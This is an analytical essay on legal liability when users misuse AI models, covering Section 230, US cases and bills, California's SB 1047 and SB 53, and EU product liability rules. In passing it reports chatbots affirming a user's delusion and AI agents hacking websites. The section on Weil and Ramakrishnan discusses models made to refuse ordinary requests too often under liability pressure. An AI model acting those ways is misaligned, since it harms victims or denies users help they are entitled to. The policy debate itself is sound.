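Developers can reply that a model responds to a user's prompt and draws on other people's writing. If the man pasted in ransomware he had found elsewhere and asked the chatbot to fix a typing error, most of the dangerous content would be someone else's. If the chatbot searched the web and repeated a criminal's instructions word for word, it would resemble a search engine, which courts have often protected. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a service loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Judges have rarely applied that test to software that blends thousands of sources into something new.

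The patient could also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over the lack of monitoring instead of the text. That approach has worked in some cases against social media companies.

In June 2023, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed Section 230 protection from claims based on an online service using or providing generative AI. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent that December, but Ted Cruz objected, and the bill lapsed in January 2025. It would not have created any new claim, so plaintiffs would still have had to win under ordinary tort law. A March 2026 draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn went further and would end Section 230 for all online services, PYMNTS reports. It would also require developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate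 Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

### What American courts have decided so far

The best-known ruling concerns harm to a user. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. According to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the judge ruled that the app could count as a product because the claims concerned its design, not the ideas it expressed. The trial court's ruling was preliminary and did not find the company liable. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case along with four related ones, so no jury or appeals court will review it.

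Several suits against OpenAI make similar allegations. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, brought one, and other plaintiffs filed seven on a single day in November 2025. These cases may establish that a chatbot is a product or that developers must look after vulnerable users. But none involves a third party who committed a crime against the victim, so the stroke patient can learn little from them about the hardest part of her claim.

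A suit from December 2025 comes closer to a case of user misuse. The estate of a woman whose son killed her alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was conspiring against him. The victim was a third party, as in the hospital case, and the developer can blame the son's crime. However, the complaint is about the chatbot's effect on the son's state of mind, and he did not use it as a tool for the killing.

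The writer Ashley St. Clair's January 2026 suit against xAI is a more direct example of misuse. She alleges that people used the company's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of her. But Grok itself produced the harmful material, whereas ransomware does its damage only when the man releases it. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland in October 2026 that it "remains unsettled" whether AI companies have a legal duty to secure their models against contributing to harm.

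Under a 2025 California law, a defendant cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. A developer can still argue that a human criminal was to blame.

### How the bills would change the patient's case

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of September 2023, as recorded in AGORA, would have let victims sue when a company's models "breach privacy, violate civil rights, or otherwise cause cognizable harms". It called for action against both "companies and perpetrators", so the senators evidently did not think a user's guilt should excuse the developer. But they did not say whether victims would have to prove carelessness, and a "cognizable" harm is one the law already recognises, so victims would have gained little until Congress filled in the details.

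Section 14 of the Center for AI Policy's Responsible Advanced AI Act was much stronger. For the severe harms it covered, it would have made liability strict, joint and several, and allowed punitive damages, which punish the defendant on top of compensating the victim. If the patient's case qualified, she would not have needed to identify a missing safeguard, and could have collected the attacker's share from the developer.

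Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin tried a different approach in September 2025 with the *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill. They were thinking mainly of children who use chatbots, judging by *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. But the bill treats almost any AI system as a product and covers financial and emotional harm as well as physical injury. The patient could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. She could also sue if the model was defective and unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

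That last claim would suit her best, because the developer would be strictly liable for the defect even if it had taken "all possible care". But the bill does not explain what makes a model defective. It requires proof of a reasonable alternative design only for the careless-design claim, so a court might excuse her from that proof or might decide that she needs it here too.

The clauses on sharing the loss help the victim less. The bill counts anyone who uses an AI system, even privately, as a "deployer", and a deployer who intentionally misuses it can be liable as if he were the developer. The attacker would therefore be liable to the victim, but he cannot pay. If the developer also contributed, each could be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This wording nearly contradicts itself, since joint and several liability normally makes each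 party liable for the whole sum. On the narrower reading, a developer responsible for 10% of the victim's $10 million loss would pay $1 million, leaving her $9 million short. The bill makes deployers liable in place of a bankrupt developer, but has no equivalent rule for a user who cannot pay.

The hospital might be unable to sue under the bill. The bill lists individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general as able to bring claims, but not companies, even though its headings refer to harm to businesses.

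In 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, drafted two model bills for state legislatures. One, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous, overcoming courts' reluctance to do so. If a model caused catastrophic harm, every frontier developer that contributed to it would be strictly, jointly and severally liable. The harm would have to include at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

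The patient's claim would therefore depend on whether the hospital counts as critical infrastructure. A large hospital network might, but a single hospital is less likely to. The bill adds up deaths and injuries over 12 months across all of a developer's models, so a series of smaller attacks could also reach the threshold. It exempts ordinary users and deployers from this liability, though other laws would still apply to them. It bars the defence that a model acted unexpectedly but has no equivalent rule about a user's crime, so a developer could still argue that its contribution was too remote.

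The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would help her more, because it has no such threshold. It would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. A court deciding whether the model was defective would consider whether its safeguards were reasonably robust against attempts to get round them. Developers, distributors and deployers would be jointly and severally liable "to the extent" that each was a proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to recognise. This seems meant to let her collect all her damages from the developer, although the phrase "to the extent" could cause the same dispute as in the AI LEAD Act.

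Congress returned to the subject in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents hacked government websites and outside companies. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking in civil and criminal courts, as Edward Graham (2026) explains in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Hawley had said it would cover reckless design by companies and reckless deployment by users. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so it would be harder for a victim to prove than carelessness. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, recommended strict liability instead. He also warned that some criminal laws require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders.

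On 7 October Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service). It would make it easier for third parties to sue a developer over harm caused by its AI agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The patient is a third party, but the draft would fit her case better if the chatbot had carried out the attack itself than if it had only written code for the man to use.

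The Senate draft that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating in September also included a duty of care for AI companies, according to Stan. None of these proposals has become law. Democrats won control of both chambers in November and are preparing more bills on liability, as EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports.

### Weil's case for strict liability and punitive damages

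The legal scholar Gabriel Weil thinks negligence is too weak a standard for frontier developers. A court can hold a company liable for skipping a known precaution, but nobody yet knows how to make the most capable models reliably safe. A developer could take every standard precaution, release a model that it still considers dangerous, and owe nothing for the harm the model causes. Strict liability would make the developer pay for that harm, which would give it a reason to do more safety research or delay the release.

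Strict liability alone gives a developer too little incentive to prevent a disaster whose damages exceed what it could pay. Suppose a release carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected loss to society is $10 billion. If the developer and its insurers could pay at most $500 billion, their expected bill is $500 million. The developer would have no financial reason to spend $2 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would spare society five times that amount in expected losses.

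Weil proposes charging the company for the missing $9.5 billion through smaller accidents that it can afford. Suppose the same release also carries a 1-in-10 chance of a limited incident, such as the hospital attack, that does $100 million in damage. If a court added $95 billion in punitive damages to the award for that incident, the company's expected bill would rise by $9.5 billion, and the $2 billion safeguard would be well worth buying.

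The punitive award is 950 times the compensation, but the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness, a condition Weil would drop. And the court would need a credible estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the correct award would be about a tenth as large.

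Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability itself, because a developer would pay for all the harm its model causes but receive only part of the benefit. For example, most people who ask a chatbot about safe doses of a common medicine need the answer, but a few will use it to hurt themselves. A company that has to pay whenever that happens will make the model refuse too often. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the information was unjustified.

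Weil answers that governments should subsidise the useful kinds of AI development. Ramakrishnan replies that even a heavily subsidised company would want its model to refuse any particular request that might lead to a lawsuit. Limiting strict liability to dangerous capabilities would reduce the problem, but courts would have to decide which capabilities count as dangerous. An ability to attack a power grid unaided seems clear enough, but an ability to find flaws in software is harder to classify because it helps the hospital's defenders as well as its attacker.

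### Blaming the user

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that liability should attach to specific applications, not to the base models underneath them. His view is persuasive when a model provides a general skill. Ramakrishnan imagines a chatbot that teaches programming so well that a novice goes on to break into a digital wallet. Holding the developer liable would be like holding a programming teacher liable for a former student's crimes. It would also be unfair to hold the developer liable if a university carelessly retrained the developer's model and the new version misdiagnosed a patient.

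The argument is much weaker in the hospital case, where the man asked for ransomware and the developer could have refused. The court can also hold both liable, the attacker for his crime and the developer for its carelessness. If only the attacker is liable, the patient gets nothing and the developer has less reason to improve its safeguards.

Some proposals protect developers only when a user is well placed to catch mistakes. The RISE Act of 2025 (text at congress.wiki) would give qualifying developers immunity for errors when professionals such as doctors use AI in their work. It would not cover the ransomware attack. Pearson (2026) takes nearly the opposite view from Ng and would shield end users from negligence claims, arguing that AI models are too complex and unpredictable for them. This would protect a careless user, but presumably not one who attacked a hospital on purpose.

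### Why liability can discourage testing

Ramakrishnan's deeper worry is that a lawsuit under any form of liability, including the negligence rule he prefers, can turn a company's own safety research into evidence against it. If the developer tests its model, learns that it can write working ransomware and releases it anyway, the patient's lawyers can use the results to show that the attack was foreseeable. Knowledge of a serious risk may also justify punitive damages. A company that never ran the test has no such results to hand over, so developers might investigate less or disclose less of what they find, although governments rely on them to discover most of the risks.

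Hawley's recklessness standard could strengthen a developer's incentive not to test its model, since liability depends on what the company knew. Strict liability should in theory weaken that incentive, because the developer pays whether or not it tested. But test results could still help the patient prove that the model contributed to the attack, and under Weil's punitive damages, any evidence of a larger danger would greatly increase what the developer owes.

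The Future of Life Institute's product bill offers a partial remedy by requiring developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. A court could draw conclusions against a company that failed to produce them. It would also consider whether the testing had been adequate, so skipping a test could count against the developer. A judge would still have to work out, after someone had been hurt, what the company should have looked for. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability is not enough, and that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check developers' safety work before harm occurs.

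## California's SB 1047 and the duty to prevent misuse

In 2024 California nearly enacted a law that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against misuse and made them liable if they were careless. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047. The Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, according to two press releases from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

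### What a developer would have had to do

Under the text that the California Legislature passed, a developer's duties began before training. A company planning a "covered" model, one above the bill's compute and cost thresholds, first had to protect it against theft and hacking, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the company's tests and safeguards and the conditions under which it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed the protocol. The company had to publish a redacted copy and show the full version to the state's attorney general on request.

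The shutdown duty covered the training run, the model and any copies the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Before carrying out a shutdown, the developer had to consider whether stopping suddenly might disrupt critical infrastructure.

After training, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and keep its test results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make any harm traceable to the model. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would "cause or materially enable" a critical harm. The same ban applied to the developer's own use of the model, except for training, testing and legal compliance.

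The bill required the developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. A senior executive had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of a model's first release and annually after that. The developer had to report any safety incident within 72 hours.

The bill's requirements did not amount to licensing, although opponents often described them that way. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) states that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime". A company that judged its model safe enough could release it without seeking approval. If the attorney general disagreed, the state had to go to court and prove its case.

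### What counted as a critical harm

The bill listed four kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it with intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
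- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The legislature did not define "mass casualties". A ransomware attack on a single hospital that injured one patient and caused $10 million in losses would have fallen far short of the bill's threshold for "critical harm", unless it was part of a much larger series of attacks.

Three exclusions narrowed the list. One excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin, writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains that because of the word "ordinary", a harm would still have counted if a model combined obscure virology papers into a usable weapon, even if a specialist could have found every paper. Covered models did not count as public sources, so a developer could not rely on this exclusion by showing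 that a rival's covered model gave the same answer.

The other exclusions dealt with causation. The developer was not responsible if its model did not materially contribute to the software that did the damage, or if its own creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable the harm. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* takes "materially" to mean that the model's help had to make a real difference to the outcome. Calvin gives the example of an attacker who could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The state would therefore have faced much the same problem of causation as the stroke patient.

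### How the bill changed between March and August

The March version relied on self-certification. Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably rule out the model having, or coming close to having, a hazardous capability. A developer that made this determination would certify it to a new Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury and be exempt from most of the other duties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quotes business groups who called this a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The committee replied that a company unable to give the assurance could still train its model if it put safeguards in place.

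In June the Assembly committee removed the exemption because it saw little sense in presuming that very large models were risky and then letting their developers opt out. It also proposed that from 2028 a developer should need a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. This was the closest SB 1047 came to licensing, though a private auditor would have made the decision. The final text required an annual audit but no certificate.

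Wiener made the largest concessions in August, many of them along lines that Anthropic had suggested.

| | March 2024 | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for models the developer judges safe | Yes | No | No |
| Main oversight body | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board | Attorney general, with a nine-member board to approve rules and guidance |
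| Developer's formal declaration | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, no new criminal liability |
| Outside audit | Optional | Certificate needed before release from 2028 | Annual from 2026, no certificate |
| Civil penalty before any harm or imminent threat | Possible | Possible | Not possible |

The perjury clause caused more alarm than its effect warranted. Perjury in California requires a person to state something they know to be false, so an honest mistake in a safety test would not have qualified. Yet Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, promoted the idea that programmers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse.

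The change in the standard of care mattered more. The original bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their precautions would work, while the final version required "reasonable care", the ordinary test in negligence. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Brookings expected the new standard to be less rigorous about safety but more legally certain, since judges have applied it for centuries.

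### Who could sue, and for how much

Only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking its safety duties. Victims gained no new right to sue, but they kept any rights they had under existing law.

The bill capped the civil penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for each later violation at 30%. For a model that took $300 million of computing to train, the caps would have been $30 million and $90 million. Penalties would have applied only to violations that, from 2026 onwards, caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. This clause is broader than Mowshowitz's summary, which mentions fines only for critical harms. If a developer had neglected a safeguard that the bill required and the hospital attack had happened as a result, the attorney general could arguably have sought a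 penalty despite the modest damage. The money would have gone into a state enforcement fund rather than to the patient.

The attorney general could also seek damages and punitive damages, and the bill capped neither. Earlier versions specified damages for "persons aggrieved", but the final text did not identify who would receive them.

The final text of SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, before a disaster occurred. Brookings wrote that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent, but the bill attached a condition like that to civil penalties, not to injunctions. Calvin notes that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he calls high but reachable. The attorney general could therefore have tried to block a reckless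 release, but could not have fined a company for having a poor safety plan that had not yet endangered anyone.

Two clauses made the liability harder to escape. One voided any term of service that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to its users. The other let a court hold a whole corporate group jointly and severally liable if a company had arranged its subsidiaries to avoid paying. This second clause applied only to affiliated companies, so it did not make the developer pay an unrelated attacker's share.

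### When someone else had fine-tuned the model

Responsibility for a modified model depended on how much computing power the modifier used. Suppose a company spends $300 million training a model and publishes its weights, when a dollar buys 10^18 operations.

A criminal group downloads the model and spends $200,000, or 2 × 10^23 operations, retraining it to attack electricity networks. The group then causes a blackout that does $800 million of damage. The retraining used far less than the 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million needed to make the group a "developer" under the bill, so the original company remains the only developer. The attorney general could sue that company if it failed to take reasonable care and its model materially enabled the attack. The company might owe a $30 million penalty, damages for the blackout and perhaps punitive damages. The criminals would still be liable under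 other laws.

Suppose a software firm spends $40 million, or 4 × 10^25 operations, retraining the same model, and attackers use the firm's version. Because the firm has crossed both thresholds, it is the developer of a new covered model and should have written its own protocol before starting. The attorney general would sue the firm. The penalty is harder to work out, because the bill did not specify whether the "cost" of training the new model included the original run. Ten per cent of the cost would be $4 million for the retraining alone, or $34 million if the original run were included.

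A firm that spent $20 million would have crossed only the cost threshold, so the original company would have stayed responsible. At these prices, a modifier could have spent almost $30 million before becoming responsible. Mowshowitz expected computing to become cheap enough by 2027 that the $10 million threshold would determine when responsibility shifted.

The bill's definition of a derivative was faulty. Read literally, it left out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million. This might have given the original company a defence in the blackout case, but the defence would probably have failed. Calvin and Mowshowitz both understood the smaller fine-tuner to have no duties, and Mowshowitz adds that the original developer is responsible for the result. The bill also required courts to interpret it liberally, and required the company's tests to cover the risk that others would modify the model.

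The Assembly committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety after so much retraining. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's advice that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples. Those examples amount to about 200,000 tokens, roughly one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training data. A person could therefore change a model's behaviour long before becoming responsible for it.

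### Could the developer of an open model comply?

Andrew Ng, who wanted liability to fall on applications, criticized the bill in TIME. He pointed out that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and that its manufacturer cannot guarantee that nobody will use it in a bomb. He expected companies to hire "armies of lawyers" to interpret the bill, and thought this burden would fall hardest on free, open-source software.

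The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the final text of SB 1047 required reasonable care, not a guarantee. The comparison also fits a company that publishes its model weights much better than one that can monitor users on its own servers.

Brooks (2024) argued in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* that developers of open models could not prevent misuse or modification. He was head of public policy at Stability AI, which publishes image-generating models. He compared expecting developers to trace a model's outputs to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. He also argued that few companies would risk an open release, because a jury would decide what "reasonable" and "appropriate" meant only at trial.

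Some of this overstated the duties. For example, the bill required traceability only "to the extent reasonably possible". The shutdown duty would not have killed open-source AI, although the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li predicted that it would. Her prediction had some basis in the June text, which limited the duty to derivatives under the developer's control but did not clearly limit it for the original model. The August text applied the same limit to both. Mowshowitz argued that open developers were in fact getting a special exemption, because nobody would have to shut down copies they could not reach.

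Wiener, quoted by Brooks, was too reassuring when he said that the bill "does nothing to stifle the power of open-source". The duty to take reasonable care over safeguards and the ban on risky releases both covered derivative models, with no exception for those outside the developer's control. Before publishing a covered model, a company would have had to consider what other people might do with it after retraining it. If the company published a dangerous model anyway, a jury might have found the release itself careless. Brookings accepts this, but adds that ordinary negligence law may already have the same effect.

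Bengio (2024), one of the most cited AI researchers and a supporter of the bill, replied that cars, electrical appliances and buildings have to meet safety rules. He wrote that he had always supported open source but did not think it was good in all circumstances.

The bill's supporters answered the charge that it would crush start-ups by pointing out that a company below the compute and cost thresholds had no safety duties. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrongly claimed that the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of cost. Calvin adds that the August amendments counted only a person's own fine-tuning, so work that others had already done on a model could not make a start-up a developer. Brooks's worry that growing budgets would bring a larger number of harmless models under the bill is more reasonable, although the state could have raised the compute threshold from 2027.

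### The complaint that it was too weak

Gabriel Weil thought the bill was too lenient on developers. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) applies his argument for strict liability to the spring 2024 version of the bill and also calls for compulsory insurance that would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. The August amendments strengthened his objection because they replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which is easier for a company to satisfy.

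Weil also criticised the penalties for depending on the cost of training. If one model took $150 million of computing to train and another took $300 million, a first violation could cost the second developer twice as much, even if the cheaper model were far more dangerous. He would have tied penalties to risk, which the law is meant to reduce, though a court would find risk much harder to measure than the cost of computing.

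In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Gary Marcus still wants Newsom to sign the bill, but complains that the state could now use it mainly after something terrible had happened, and that rich companies "may make mincemeat" of the reasonable-care standard. He underrates injunctions, but losing the penalties for careless conduct before any harm occurred did weaken the bill.

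### Why Newsom vetoed it

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agrees that California should not wait for a catastrophe before passing a law, and that it may need to act without Congress. He objects that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by overlooking small models, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of large ones.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the senator's office, Wiener complains that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two criticisms would indeed change the bill in opposite directions, one by covering more models and the other by covering fewer uses. Newsom was still right about small models. The state agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold, so a dangerous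 model that cost less would have stayed outside the law. However, signing the bill would not have widened that gap, and the veto left the largest models uncovered too.

### What survived in California and New York

Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for Wiener's next bill, SB 53. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes SB 53 as shifting the focus from liability to transparency. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

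SB 53 kept the written safety plan, whistleblower protections and incident reports, though developers now normally have 15 days to report instead of 72 hours. It has no duty of reasonable care, no compulsory shutdown switch and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. The bill originally required audits from 2030, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that amendments removed this requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For the $300 million model, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty 30 times that maximum for a first violation.

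SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the plan it publishes, and it bars all frontier developers, large or small, from misleading the public about catastrophic risks. If a company promises to monitor users for signs of bioweapons work and then does not, the attorney general can seek a penalty. SB 53 does not make the company liable if a user then carries out an attack, but the victims' lawyers could use the plan as evidence in a negligence case.

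SB 53 also covers less misuse than SB 1047 would have. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, but it includes cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A developer's plan under SB 53 therefore need not address a model that gives a human hacker precise instructions for bringing down a power grid, which SB 1047 would have covered.

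New York's RAISE Act was stronger when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. It carried penalties of up to $30 million for repeat offences, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewritten act drops the ban and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, as SB 1047 did, but like SB 53 it does not make developers liable for what users do with a model.

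## How European and British law treat harm done by a user

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed two directives to help people sue over harm from AI. A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its own law. The AI Liability Directive would have covered claims based on fault. The new Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability on manufacturers of defective products. The EU adopted the Product Liability Directive in October 2024, but the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive a year later.

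### What the AI Liability Directive would have done

The European Parliament voted in 2020 for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, according to *AI liability directive*, its page tracking the proposal. The Commission's draft instead kept fault as the basis of a claim and left each country to define it. The draft would have helped victims mainly with evidence and causation.

A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. The victim would have needed a plausible case and would have had to try to get the evidence from the company first. If the company had disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

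The court would also have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's behaviour, under three conditions:

1. The victim had proved the fault, or the court had presumed it because the defendant withheld evidence. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
2. It was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced what the system produced or failed to produce.
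3. The victim had proved that this output, or the lack of one, led to the damage.

Suppose a company skips a legally required test of how well its delivery drone sees in poor light, and the drone hits a pedestrian at dusk. The pedestrian can prove both facts. Without the presumption, she would also have to prove that the test would have changed how the software steered, which may be impossible.

For high-risk systems, the draft's presumption applied only if the provider had breached certain AI Act duties, and it did not apply if the victim could reasonably get the evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. For other systems, it applied only if the court thought proving the link would be excessively difficult. The defendant could always rebut the presumption.

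The proposed AI Liability Directive would have done little to help a victim sue a developer whose user had committed a crime. The victim would still have had to prove that the developer was at fault for not stopping the user, and that the model's output led to her loss despite the user's decision to misuse it. The courts' proposed power to order disclosure of evidence would not usually have covered chatbots, because most are not high-risk systems under the AI Act. A September 2024 study for the European Parliament recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI.

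### Whether the Commission was right to withdraw it

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, and published the formal notice that October. It said it was withdrawing the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on the text, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*. The Commission left open whether to present a new proposal or try another approach.

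The Commission had some grounds for pessimism, since members of the Parliament's legal affairs committee had disagreed in December 2024 about whether Europe needed common rules. In May 2025, after the Commission had announced the withdrawal, the internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary.

The legal scholar Mindy Duffourc's more basic objection, in Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*, is that the draft never explained what counts as fault when an AI system causes harm. If a hospital uses an accurate but inscrutable diagnostic system and the system makes a mistake, it may be unclear whether anyone was at fault, and a presumption about causation does not help. She expects national courts to adapt their existing law. But they may do so slowly and in 27 different ways, and until then victims will have the same trouble getting evidence.

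The argument resumed in October 2026, after AI agents from American companies hacked outside organisations. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba calling the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, had also said that the Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

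Kokalari's reply does not address compensation. Officials can fine a developer under the AI Act, but the victim receives none of the money. Even so, reviving the 2022 text would not achieve what van Sparrentak wants, because it would make claims easier to prove without creating any new ground for liability.

### What counts as a defective product

Article 4 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lists software as a product, a classification that American courts have left open. The directive's preamble, which appears in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024), states that software includes AI systems, whether they run on the customer's device or in the cloud, and that their developers count as manufacturers. Non-commercial open-source software is exempt.

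The directive covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May changed the date in the original text from 9 to 8 December. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. A model released in November 2026 would normally remain under the old rules, but a later update that substantially changed its functions or risks could make it count as a new product.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers, among other things, the product's design, its instructions, its cybersecurity and whether it can keep learning after sale. Listing every possible danger in the manual does not make an unsafe product acceptable. If a manufacturer designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, it remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

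The court also considers "reasonably foreseeable use", which includes some misuse. The preamble gives the examples of a machine operator who loses concentration and the predictable behaviour of children, but does not mention criminals. In a passage on obvious malfunctions, it describes foreseeable use as including what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". This wording suggests that the drafters did not have deliberate crime in mind.

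Only individuals have a right to compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for work.

If one of these occurs, the victim can recover the resulting financial losses, such as lost wages after an injury. Whether she can also recover for pain and suffering depends on national law. The directive drops the old €500 deduction for property damage (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*) and does not let countries cap a manufacturer's liability, as Germany currently does at €85 million.

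### How a victim would prove the claim

The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which may include compiling new documents. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also presume part of what she must prove.

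| What the victim shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke compulsory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
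| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both |

The last presumption could matter most for AI. Under the preamble, machine learning is a possible source of difficulty, and victims are not expected to explain how the system works. Sweden and Finland dropped the word "excessive" from their draft laws, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), which might make the presumption easier to use there. The manufacturer can rebut all five presumptions.

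These rules could give victims access to a developer's safety tests, which raises Ramakrishnan's worry that companies will test less. *The New EU Product Liability Reform*, a law firm memorandum (Michot and Kristensen, 2026), adds that claimants might also obtain advice from a company's in-house lawyers, which is largely unprotected in Germany and Italy. But testing less is also risky, because a court may presume a defect if the developer skipped a test that the AI Act required.

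### A fraudster clones a voice

Suppose a fraudster uses an AI model to imitate a man's voice, phones his mother in Hamburg and persuades her to transfer €40,000 for an emergency operation. The police never find the fraudster, so she sues the model's developer.

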